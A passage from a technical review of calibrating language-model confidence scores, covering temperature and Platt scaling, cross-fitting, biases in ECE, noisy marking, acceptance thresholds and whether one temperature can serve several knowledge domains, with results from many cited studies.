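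| Model | Temperature scaling | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral | 0.056 | 0.253 |

CALM did raise accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, which a temperature can't do.

### What one temperature leaves uncorrected

A single temperature makes every answer more confident or every answer less confident. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, the fitted temperature is a compromise, as it was for the two halves with accuracies of 70% and 85%. Separate temperatures can help if those groups can be identified in advance, for example by domain.

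Temperature scaling also can't remove a preference for a particular option. Suppose a model's logit for option A is always 1 too high. A temperature of 2 reduces this advantage to 0.5, but it also halves the real differences between the options, so every question the model got wrong because of the preference stays wrong. Subtracting 1 from A's logit before fitting the temperature would correct those answers.

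## Checking the fit on questions it has not seen

A fitted temperature has the lowest log loss on the questions used to fit it, so it looks slightly better on those questions than on new ones. The difference is small because the fit has only one parameter. Fitting on *n* questions typically makes the mean log loss look about 1/*n* nats too low, or 0.01 nats for 100 questions. More flexible maps can look much better than they are. For example, a binned map has zero ECE on the fitting questions by construction, however badly it does on new ones.

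Khan and Misri measured this on Laya, the 421-million-parameter model they had used to compare top probability with the entropy score. Laya doesn't generate text, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models that do. The 1,065 questions are mostly about support tickets, hardware faults, sentiment and urgency. A language model wrote each one to match a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing that label. Khan and Misri dropped the questions where the two labels differed, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that language model.

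They grouped the questions by type and number of options, not by subject, and fitted a separate map to the top probabilities in each group. The group average in this table is the unweighted mean of the groups' ECEs. Without any fitting, it was 0.143.

| Map | Group average, fitting questions | Group average, new questions | Group average, new questions, mean of ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
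| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Binned map | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic map | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling did equally well on the questions used for fitting and on unseen questions. The isotonic map looked perfect on the fitting questions but had the largest error on the unseen ones, partly because it gave every yes-or-no answer a score of exactly 0 or 1.

### Cross-fitting

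Khan and Misri got their "new" questions by cross-fitting, which makes every marked answer usable for both fitting and testing:

1. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Fit the map on four folds and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat this until every fold has a score from a map fitted without it.
4. Compute the ECE and the other measures on all the scores together.

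A final fit on all the questions then gives the temperature to use. Rewordings of one question, or several questions about one passage, belong in the same fold, because otherwise the test questions are not really new.

Which method does best depends on the random split. On the first split, the binned map had the lowest error, but averaged over ten splits, Platt scaling was clearly best and the other three were almost equal. A ranking from a single split is weak evidence when the differences are this small.

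Error bars should also include the uncertainty of the fit. Khan and Misri resample the answers after fitting, so their intervals leave it out. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) refits the temperatures in each of 1,000 resamples. Resampling tends to raise a small ECE, so a few estimates fall below their intervals, such as an ECE of 0.037 with an interval from 0.042 to 0.117.

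*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) trained its own models, so it set aside every fifth validation question beforehand and used them only to fit temperatures. It fitted one temperature for the whole model and then an adjustment for each question type with at least ten questions.

Testing on separate data can show that a fit made calibration worse. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) fitted temperatures on one part of the data and tested them on another. The fitted temperatures cut ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on multiple-choice questions, but raised it from 0.012 to 0.030 on yes-or-no questions, which had needed little correction.

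### Holding out a whole question set

Random folds put questions from the same source in both the fitting and test data. To make the test harder, Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question sets and scored the seventh, repeating this for each set. The group average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random folds and 0.143 without fitting. ECE fell on five sets but rose from 0.058 to 0.092 on the multilingual questions and from 0.143 to 0.156 on the urgency ratings.

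Much of the difference between 0.073 and 0.099 may come from missing data. All 25 yes-or-no questions were in one set, so holding out that set left no yes-or-no questions to fit on, and they presumably kept their original scores. Their ECE would then have stayed at 0.154 instead of falling to 0.068, adding about 0.02 to the group average. The rating questions had a similar problem, since 78 of the 89 were in the urgency set.

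The results for other versions of the model are a stronger warning. Khan and Misri repeated both tests on 33 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), including the original. Using one temperature per group lowered the group average for 31 checkpoints with random folds, but for only 21 with a whole set held out. Thirty of the checkpoints came from variants of one training recipe, so they are not independent cases. Most were already fairly well calibrated, which left less room for improvement.

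Even the held-out sets came from the same language model as the rest, so real questions could give worse results. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, reports such a case. It measures calibration error with smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby scores. For one training run, the fitted temperature raised this error from 0.027 to 0.045 on support questions left out of its training. The released model used a temperature of 1.26, although a temperature of 1 would have given an error of only 0.036 on the held-out questions. Its developers kept to the selection rule they had fixed before seeing that result; switching to 1 afterwards would have meant fitting the temperature on the held-out questions.

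### Choosing the bins

Opposite errors inside one bin can cancel. Suppose half the answers in the top bin score 0.82 and are always right, while the other half score 0.98 and are right 80% of the time. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the gap between them is zero, although every score is off by 0.18. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) includes a short program that uses this effect to get an ECE of 0.003 from extremely miscalibrated predictions.

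Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer answers, so its accuracy is noisier. Khan and Misri tried five binning rules. The group average ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 before fitting temperatures and from 0.065 to 0.091 after, so fitting made much more difference than the choice of bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) similarly finds that binned values are close to those from a smoothed version of ECE, and suggests that the measure's theoretical flaws rarely matter in practice. Two ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08 from studies with different bins are still too close to rank.

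### What a calibrated model would get by chance

Even perfectly calibrated scores have an ECE above zero, because the accuracy in a bin of limited size is rarely exactly right. Ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being right will often include seven or nine correct ones. ECE counts both as errors. On average, a calibrated model's ECE is about

$$0.8\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\sqrt{\frac{c_b(1-c_b)}{n_b}}$$

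where bin *b* has $n_b$ of the *n* answers and a mean confidence of $c_b$. For the invented table of 100 answers in the first section, this gives 0.05, compared with the measured 0.13. With ten equally full bins and scores near 0.8, the chance level is about 0.10 for 100 answers, 0.05 for 400 and 0.02 for 2,500.

A simulation is more exact and needs no new answers. Mark each answer right at random with a probability equal to its score, compute the ECE with the same bins, and repeat this a few hundred times. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, divide the measured ECE by the average of 200 simulated ones. The ratio averages 1 for a calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance. Khan and Misri instead used the value that only 5% of 300 simulations exceeded:

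| Group | Questions | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Chance level | Fitted T | ECE after cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | −0.054 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.75 | 0.051 |
| Choice, 12 options | 270 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.036 | 4.20 | 0.059 |
| Rating | 89 | +0.083 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 1.03 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −0.117 | 0.154 | 0.195 | 0.47 | 0.068 |

Only the twelve-option group was clearly miscalibrated. The yes-or-no group had an ECE of 0.154, but 25 calibrated answers could easily produce that.

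The chance level depends on the scores, so it has to be recomputed after the fit. For 270 calibrated answers, ECE averages about 0.01 if all the scores are near 0.95, and about 0.05 if they are near 0.7 and spread over six bins. The ECE of 0.059 that remains in the twelve-option group may therefore be mostly due to chance.

This bias makes improvements look smaller than they are. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) both find that it grows as calibration improves. If a fit reduces the true ECE from 0.10 to zero, the ECE measured on 400 test answers might still be 0.05. Collecting more answers helps only if each bin receives more of them. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that a calibrated model's measured ECE never approaches zero if the bins narrow as the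 sample grows, so that each keeps only a limited number of answers.

*V-ECE* (2026) traces the bias to using the same answers twice, once to estimate each bin's accuracy and once to measure the gap. The alternative is to use some of the answers to decide whether each bin is overconfident or underconfident, and the rest to measure the gap in that direction. If the direction is wrong, the gap counts as negative. This removes the upward bias, but the estimate tends to be too low.

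### Errors that cancel between groups

Laya's pooled ECE over all 1,065 questions was 0.073, about half the group average of 0.143. Its confidence scores were too high on the twelve-option questions and too low on the larger group with three to five options, so the errors partly cancelled in the shared bins.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the group average gives 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as 681 choice questions. The two small groups, whose errors could be due to chance, account for half of the 0.143. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.107, which falls to 0.059 after fitting. There was still a real error that did not show in the pooled figure, but it was smaller than 0.143 suggests.

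Using one temperature for all the questions worsened the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The fitted value was 2.43, too low for the twelve-option group and much too high for the group with three to five options. The group-average ECE rose to 0.210.

Opposite errors can cancel inside a group as well. Among the questions with three to five options, confidence was 0.22 below accuracy in Japanese and 0.15 above it in Arabic. Some of that difference must be due to chance, because each language had few questions.

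The temperatures in the table multiply those Laya's software had already applied. For questions with twelve options, the settings file contained 0.1006, the software raised this to its minimum of 0.5, and the fit implied a combined temperature of 2.10. Anyone checking a model should therefore record the temperature the software applies, which may differ from the one in the settings file.

The multiplier of 4.20 is uncertain. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals, and 99% of the twelve-option questions had at least one option stored as zero. Replacing the zeros with 10⁻⁹ gave 4.20, but 10⁻⁶ gave 2.84 and 0.00005 gave 2.25. The group average after fitting hardly changed, because the replacement value and the temperature partly offset each other. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) analyses the same 270 questions and reports an ECE of 0.046 at a multiplier of 4.3. This is lower than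 Khan and Misri's 0.059, as expected, because 4.3 is the multiplier that gives the lowest ECE on those questions.

### Measures to report beside ECE

The difference between confidence and accuracy, with its sign, shows whether the temperature should go up or down. ECE loses this information. Log loss and the Brier score need no bins and also reward good discrimination. These are Khan and Misri's results on the first split, with both measures applied to whether the chosen answer was right:

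| | Pooled ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.073 | 0.694 | 0.184 |
| One temperature for all | 0.173 | 0.660 | 0.219 |
| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.508 | 0.169 |
| Platt scaling per group | 0.036 | 0.534 | 0.170 |

The single temperature lowered the log loss but worsened both other measures, so reporting log loss alone would have made the fit look successful. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and it fell because the temperature reduced the confidence of those mistakes on the twelve-option questions.

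The last two rows raise a doubt about Platt scaling's lower group average ECE over ten splits (0.046, compared with 0.078 for the temperature). On this split, Platt scaling was no better on the Brier score and worse on log loss. Khan and Misri did not test why its ECE was lower, but part of the reason may be that it squeezes the scores into fewer bins, which lowers ECE by chance. On the twelve-option questions, it turns original scores of 0.99 and above into scores between about 0.67 and 0.86, while with the temperature the middle 80% of the group's scores range from 0.41 to 0.93.

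A measure of ranking, such as AUROC, should accompany these. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev, a commercial model available only through an online service, was underconfident on every question in their main calibration tests but was the best, or tied for best, at ranking its own errors. Its poor calibration could still lead to worse decisions. When some mistakes were more serious than others, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss according to Jev's probabilities could result in greater losses than taking its top answer.

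### How many marked answers it takes

Khan and Misri limited the number of fitting questions per group and measured the error on the other folds. With ten questions per group, temperature scaling reached a group-average error of 0.089, and using 320 lowered this only to 0.078. To bring the error below 65% of its original value, Platt scaling needed 20 questions per group, the binned map about 40, and the isotonic map 80. With 40 or more questions per group, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling.

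Ten answers can be enough to fit a temperature, but checking it takes far more, so most of the marking effort should go into the test questions. Resampling the 25 yes-or-no questions gave temperatures from 0.20 to 0.88, and resampling the 270 twelve-option questions gave temperatures from 3.59 to 4.54.

### Altered text

Khan and Misri also altered the questions in six ways, including adding typing errors, cutting the text in half and putting everything in capitals. They fitted a binned map on the clean text and applied it to the altered text. Capitals did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising the group average from 0.170 to 0.260. The clean-text map reduced that average to 0.169, which was 63% of the improvement from a map fitted on the capitalised text, which reduced it to 0.116. For one of the retrained checkpoints, the clean-text map achieved only 38% of the improvement,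 reducing the error from 0.202 to 0.160, while a new map reduced it to 0.091.

### Errors in the marking

All these measures assume that someone has marked the answers correctly. Suppose a marker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then

$$0.10 + 0.85 \times \text{true accuracy}$$

Answers that are right 98% of the time appear right 93% of the time, and answers that are right 40% of the time appear right 44% of the time. Perfectly calibrated scores would therefore look overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, and a temperature fitted to these marks would flatten them unnecessarily. Marking more answers doesn't reduce this error.

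Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tested this on ordinary yes-or-no classifiers with simulated annotators who sometimes gave the wrong label. On income data, fitting a temperature to the annotators' average raised the true ECE from 6.6% to 12.2%, while correcting for the annotators' error rates before fitting lowered it to 3.0%. On another dataset, the corrected temperature still raised the ECE, from 10.7% to 12.1%. They also fitted a binned map to human votes on photographs of animals and vehicles. It scored much better against those votes but worse against the reference labels.

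If the marker's two rates are known, reversing the equation above gives an estimate of the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models used as markers, with intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the test answers and the human-checked sample. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies a similar correction to the accuracy in each bin when a known share of the answer key is wrong at random. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them, so each model needs its own check.

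These corrections don't account for marking mistakes that depend on the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if the score and the marking method both favour answers of a certain length, this distorts the score's AUROC. Of the seven marking methods they tested, using a language model as the marker had the least length bias.

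ECE can also fail to reveal bad labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an experiment with wrong labels in both the training and the fitting data. The model's confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, and 4.6 points below it when 10% of the labels were wrong. The ECE fell only from 7.0% to 6.4%, because the error had changed direction.

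The obvious precaution is to have a person check a sample of the marks. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a person marked 50 answers from each model for each type of question and agreed with the language model's marks on 98% to 100%. Samples of this size can miss a moderate error rate. Even if the person agrees with all 50 marks, the error rate could still be almost 6%. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* used different language models to mark the training and test answers, so that a method couldn't gain by learning how one model marks. Khan and Misri removed the 37 questions on which a second language model disagreed with the label, and the group averages hardly changed, at 0.138 before fitting and 0.070 after. That is reassuring, but two language models can make the same mistake.

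### What a threshold delivers

With Laya's original scores, a threshold of 0.9 accepted 34.0% of the answers, of which 16.0% were wrong. With one fitted temperature per group, the same threshold accepted 29.0%, of which 5.8% were wrong.

Khan and Misri also chose thresholds to meet a target. On four folds they found the lowest threshold with at most 10% errors, then applied it to the fifth:

| Rule | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Splits that met the target |
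|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| One threshold, fitted scores | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
| One threshold per group, original scores | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

The single threshold on the original scores did badly because of the twelve-option questions. Laya gave 184 of those answers a score of at least 0.99, but only 82.1% of them were right, so a threshold low enough to accept answers from other groups also accepted these. Separate thresholds solved this without temperature scaling. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating the groups separately, although a single threshold on fitted scores is simpler to run.

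If accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and checking an answer by hand counts as a loss of 0.1, the average loss per question was 0.103 with the original scores and 0.090 with the fitted ones. Checking every answer by hand, which requires no scores, would have given an average loss of 0.100, lower than with the original scores but higher than with the fitted ones.

Neither of the better rules reliably kept errors below 10%. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets a target favours thresholds where accuracy on the fitting questions was high by chance. Requiring the lower confidence bound on accuracy to meet the target, instead of the measured accuracy, corrects for this. Being 95% sure that accepted answers are right at least 95% of the time requires 59 answers with no mistakes, or 93 with one.

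In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared the two approaches on Laya and Jev. Thresholds based on the measured accuracy alone fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which chooses a threshold through a series of statistical tests, fell short in none. Its guarantee holds only for questions like those used to set the threshold, and it failed in some cases on newly collected questions. When Brom set a threshold for Jev on English text with a promised accuracy of 95%, that accuracy held in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

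### What a study has to report

Readers need the following to judge whether scores are calibrated:

- the model version, the prompt, and how the score was computed, including any sampling temperature;
- where the fitting and test questions came from, how the researchers kept them apart, and the result with a whole question set held out;
- the number of test answers, the accuracy and the signed gap in each group, as well as the pooled figures;
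- ECE before and after the fit, with the binning rule and the chance level for both;
- log loss, Brier score and AUROC before and after the fit;
- each fitted temperature with an interval, what the fit minimised, how it treated stored zeros, and the temperature the software applies in use;
- who or what marked the answers, and the marker's error rates on right and wrong answers in a human-checked sample;
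- for any threshold, the share of answers accepted and the errors among them on new questions, in each group.

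## Using one scale across knowledge domains

A single threshold for medicine, law and history makes sense only if a score of 0.8 is equally trustworthy in all three. Scores are comparable if, for every score *s*, the quantity

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{domain}=d)$$

is the same in every domain *d*. The average scores may still differ. A model can average 0.9 in history and 0.6 in medicine, provided that answers with the same score are right equally often.

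Scores are comparable across domains if answers with the same score are equally accurate in every domain. Calibration on the pool of all questions doesn't guarantee this. It only requires the accuracy at each score to match the score on average over the domains, so the accuracy can be below the score in one domain and above it in another. If the scores are comparable and the pool is calibrated, then every domain is calibrated too.

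Calibrating the top probability in every domain makes it comparable across domains, but entropy needs a separate check because two calibrated distributions with the same entropy can differ in accuracy. If one shape of distribution is common in medicine and another in law, the same entropy score will correspond to different accuracies in the two subjects, even at the correct temperatures. Comparing the accuracy of answers with similar scores between domains tests this directly. With 100 answers per domain and an accuracy near 85%, a difference of up to 10 points could be due to chance.

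### Two domains with the same logits

Suppose half the questions come from each of two domains, every question has two options, and the model's choice always has a logit 3 higher than the other option's. That choice is right 80% of the time in one domain and 95% in the other.

| | T | Confidence in the 80% domain | Confidence in the 95% domain | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.424 |
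| One temperature | 1.54 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.377 |
| One per domain | 2.16 and 1.02 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.349 |

The single temperature calibrates confidence on the pooled answers but leaves it off by 7.5 points in each domain. Across the pool, confidence and accuracy are both 87.5%, so the ECE is zero, and the log loss has fallen. A rule that accepts answers with confidence above 0.85 would accept everything, including answers from a domain where one in five is wrong.

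No other correction based only on the scores would help, because the two domains have identical logits and would therefore get identical corrected scores. The correction has to use other information, such as the domain.

The single temperature also depends on the mix of questions. The fitted value would be 2.02 if 90% of the questions came from the harder domain, and 1.13 if only 10% did. A temperature of 1.54, fitted on an even mix, will give overconfident scores on a new pool drawn mostly from the harder domain, even though nothing has changed within either domain.

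### Why domains differ

The same temperature works for easy and hard subjects if the model's probabilities fall as much as its accuracy does on the harder ones. If the probabilities fall too little, the model is overconfident on hard subjects relative to easy ones, and if they fall too much, it is underconfident.

One reason confidence may fall too little is that a model may still produce fluent, confident answers about a subject even when it has seen little training text on it.

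**Ambiguity** has the opposite effect when a question has several right answers. Wang and colleagues found that confidence scores based on semantic entropy were too high on questions with one correct answer and too low on questions with six, so a model can look underconfident in a subject with many open-ended questions.

The effect of a temperature T depends on the number of answer options. If the top option leads each of the others by 3 logits, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.82 when there are two options, but from 0.65 to 0.29 when there are twelve.

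**Answer length** matters for a similar reason when the temperature acts on individual tokens. If each token in an answer has a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative has the rest, T = 1.5 lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.95 to 0.88 and that of a ten-token answer from 0.60 to 0.27.

The last two are differences in format rather than knowledge, and they are the easiest to remove. Questions in every domain can have the same number of options and ask for short answers.

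### Different subjects in the same format

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained small Chinese models to answer questions with listed options in four domains: general, medicine, law and finance. They fitted one temperature to each model on 1,993 validation questions, then tested it on about 300,000 others. These are the ECEs, in per cent, before and after scaling the same logits:

| | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
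|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted T | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| General | 3.03 → 1.69 | 3.01 → 1.93 | 3.25 → 2.89 |
| Medicine | 0.17 → 1.13 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.21 |
| Law | 5.70 → 4.03 | 3.78 → 3.28 | 1.65 → 1.33 |
| Finance | 1.50 → 3.06 | 1.98 → 1.86 | 1.40 → 1.77 |
| All questions pooled | 1.07 → 0.28 | 1.49 → 0.64 | 1.26 → 0.98 |

The smallest model behaves like the two-domain example. Before scaling, it was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and almost perfectly calibrated on medical ones. The fitted temperature left general questions overconfident by 1.4 points and made medicine and finance underconfident by 1.1 and 2.0 points. About two thirds of the test questions were medical and most of the rest were general, so the errors in those two domains nearly cancelled when pooled. The pooled ECE fell to 0.28%, although no domain had an ECE below 1.1%.

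Overall, though, these results are fairly favourable to a shared temperature. It reduced ECE in nine of the twelve cases, and the three increases were all below 2 points. The increase for the largest model in finance may mean little, because by the formula in the previous section, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 1.3% on the roughly 3,600 finance questions. The increases for the smallest model are too large to dismiss this way. The shared temperature probably did well partly because Yan and Guo had trained the models on 13 million examples from the same four domains, which left little miscalibration in any domain.

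Models without this training can vary much more. Yan and Guo reprint another team's results on the same benchmark, in which a model called Open-Jev had an ECE of 2.9% in medicine and 23.2% in law.

A domain can also be too broad for a single temperature. The general questions included 3,151 about a product catalogue. The largest model had an ECE of 22.6% on these, compared with about 3% on general questions as a whole. A separate temperature for the general domain would have done little to improve calibration on the catalogue questions.

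Whether two domains can share a temperature depends on how close their individual temperatures are. With two answer options, a temperature that is 10% too high or too low changes the confidence by at most about 2 percentage points. If the true confidence is 0.80, a temperature 30% too high gives 0.74, and one 50% too high gives 0.72. The effect can be larger with more options.

By this standard, a single temperature works across domains for some models but not others. In Lamb and colleagues' tests using the sum of length-normalised probabilities, Qwen's fitted temperatures for the three question sets were all within 10% of 2.2, while Ministral's ranged from 1.09 to 1.70.

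### When the kind of question changes too

Jin and colleagues ran a harsher test. They fitted temperatures on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written responses, and applied them to multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and other school and university subjects. For comparison, the last column repeats the ECEs from fitting on multiple-choice questions:

| Model | No scaling | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on multiple choice |
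|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on the other domain made calibration worse for two models and better for the other two. For OLMo 2, it did almost as well as one fitted on the same kind of question as the test. Jin and colleagues say that a temperature fitted on one domain "does not generalize across domains", which is too strong because the result depends so much on the model. The test also changes the question format, since Alpaca has no option letters, so it can't show how much the change of subject alone worsened calibration.

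CALM, the paper's method of retraining the model, had a lower ECE than the borrowed temperature on three of the four models. It also lowered accuracy on three of the four, with the largest drop on Mistral, from 59.8% to 51.6%.

A second test kept the format fixed. Training used PopQA, a set of short-answer questions about named entities, and testing used TriviaQA. Confidence was the share of sampled answers with the same meaning as the selected one. The average calibration error over the four models was 0.085 without correction and 0.067 with CALM. The other training methods increased the error, including a simple penalty on low entropy, which raised it to 0.102. These results show that changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a confidence scale that carries over to another dataset. They aren't direct evidence about sharing a temperature, because the test didn't include temperature scaling.

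Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested transfer in every direction between four question sets. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether each of its own answers was correct and used the probability of "True", relative to "False", as the raw score. They then fitted a binned map on one set and applied it to another. A binned map isn't a temperature, but it raises the same question of whether a correction learned in one place works elsewhere. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

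| Tested on (accuracy) | Raw score | Map from MMLU | Map from MMLU-Pro | Map from TriviaQA | Map from PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (83%) | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.195 | 0.439 |
| MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.184 | 0.255 | 0.461 |
| TriviaQA (62%) | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| PopQA (21%) | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.242 | 0.148 |

Moving the map between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder set of the same kind, made the scores almost no worse. Seven of the twelve transfers were better than using the raw score. The other five, all involving PopQA, were worse. The model gets only 21% of the PopQA questions right, so a map learned there gives scores far too low for MMLU, and a map learned on MMLU gives scores far too high for PopQA.

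The successful exchange of maps between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is weak evidence that their scores carry shared information. Giving every MMLU answer a score of 0.83, the overall accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.139, almost the same as the 0.137 from the map fitted on MMLU itself. The raw score therefore did little to separate right MMLU answers from wrong ones, and the map mostly replaced it with the average accuracy. Because that average is similar in the two sets, the maps could be exchanged even if the scores carried no shared information.

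Anyone deciding whether to reuse one domain's temperature correction in another should therefore first compare the model's accuracy in the two domains. A few dozen graded answers are enough to distinguish 21% accuracy from 83%.

### A threshold when the mix changes

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied thresholds instead of temperatures. They used marked questions to choose a threshold so that, with high confidence, no more than 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. When they then changed the proportions of the question groups, a single threshold let through more than 10% wrong answers in 47% of trials in the worst case.

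To fix this, Salem and colleagues give each group its own threshold and arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. The system first tries the threshold of the most specific group. If that group has no reliable threshold, or its threshold rejects the answer, the system tries the next group up. The questions that reach a broader threshold are therefore harder than average. Salem and colleagues set that threshold using only these questions, because setting it on all the questions would have made it too lenient.

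On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of the three models. (Zero failures in 500 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.) But the share of questions the system answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, it sometimes answered no questions.

Grouping by subject alone didn't lower the failure rate on ARC Challenge. When Salem and colleagues removed the difficulty levels, the rate went back up to 11%, the same as with a single threshold.

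Separate thresholds also require many marked answers. Showing with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is below 10% requires at least 29 accepted answers, all correct. If five groups share the 5% risk of failure equally, each needs at least 44.

### When low entropy goes with wrong answers

All the corrections so far assume that, within a domain, a more confident answer is more likely to be right. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) found an exception in citations, where the models generated invented references with more confidence than real ones. Across their whole test, which covered four model families, token entropy was still a reasonable guide to errors, with an AUROC of 0.757.

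The pooled figure does not show this. It could happen because an invented reference can combine common surnames with a typical title, while a real one may contain an unusual name.

Temperature scaling can't correct a domain in which higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. Suppose half of a domain's two-option questions have a logit gap of 3 and an accuracy of 40%, and the other half have a gap of 1 and an accuracy of 80%. The AUROC is 0.29, and any positive temperature leaves the first half with the higher confidence. The log loss keeps falling as T rises, so the fit has no finite solution and pushes every score towards 0.5, removing the little information the scores held.

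Platt scaling with a reversed slope could give the two halves their correct scores of 0.4 and 0.8. But it would have to be limited to this domain, because in an ordinary domain it would reverse a useful ranking of answers. It would also fail once the model stopped making this kind of mistake. For citations, looking up the reference is safer than relying on any function of the entropy.

A very high fitted temperature in one domain is therefore a warning sign, as is an AUROC below 0.5 that isn't caused by a reversed sign in the software.

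### A temperature for each domain

Yan and Guo recommend fitting a temperature for each domain when the domain of each question is known in use. This completely fixes the two-domain example, but it leaves fewer answers for each fit. In the domain with 80% accuracy, 50 marked answers would give a 95% interval for T of about 1.4 to 4.3. With 200 answers, it would be about 1.7 to 2.9.

A compromise is to pull each domain's temperature towards a common value, and to pull harder when the domain has few answers:

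$$\ln T_d^{*} = \frac{n_d}{n_d+m}\,\ln T_d + \frac{m}{n_d+m}\,\ln T_{\text{common}}$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of marked answers in the domain, $T_d$ is the temperature fitted to them, and *m* is the weight given to the common value, counted in answers. With *m* = 50, $T_d$ = 2.16 and a common value of 1.54, a domain with 50 marked answers gets a temperature of 1.82 and one with 450 gets 2.09. A domain with no marked answers gets the common value, 1.54. The best *m* is the one that gives the lowest log loss on questions kept out of the fit.

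The two-level fit in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* is a simpler version of the same idea that applies each question type's adjustment either in full or not at all. The method would also work with subjects in place of question types.

In some domains a temperature is the wrong tool even with plenty of data. If the score is the probability of "True" in a self-check, and it is above 0.5, no temperature can bring it below 0.5. Fedorova and colleagues' PopQA answers were right only 21% of the time, so many of them needed scores well below that. Platt scaling can do this because it adds a shift:

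$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+b)}}$$

With *b* = 0, Platt scaling is temperature scaling with T = 1/*w*. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on another kind of score, the confidence a reader would take from an answer's wording, and reports that Platt scaling was consistently better across five models and three question sets. However, Platt scaling needs more care when moved to a new domain, because the shift *b* partly reflects the accuracy of answers in the old domain.

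### When the domain is unknown

Lamb and colleagues refit the temperature for each question set. They argue for this mainly on practical grounds, since the temperature is a single number, takes little compute to find, and fits into existing software. They also praise the temperature for being "global", meaning that it is the same for every token of an answer rather than for every subject.

Refitting the temperature works well for a hospital tool that only gets medical questions. For a general assistant, the subject of the next question isn't known in advance, so there may be no suitable temperature to pick. Jin and colleagues consider this a major drawback of temperature scaling for language models and argue that a robust model should be calibrated on many tasks without tuning for each. Their objection holds, although their results don't yet show that retraining produces such a model.

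One option is to have a classifier guess the domain from the question. Suppose answers with a given score are correct 80% of the time in one domain and 95% of the time in another. If the classifier gives a question a 70% chance of belonging to the first domain and a 30% chance of belonging to the second, the right confidence is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.845. This assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

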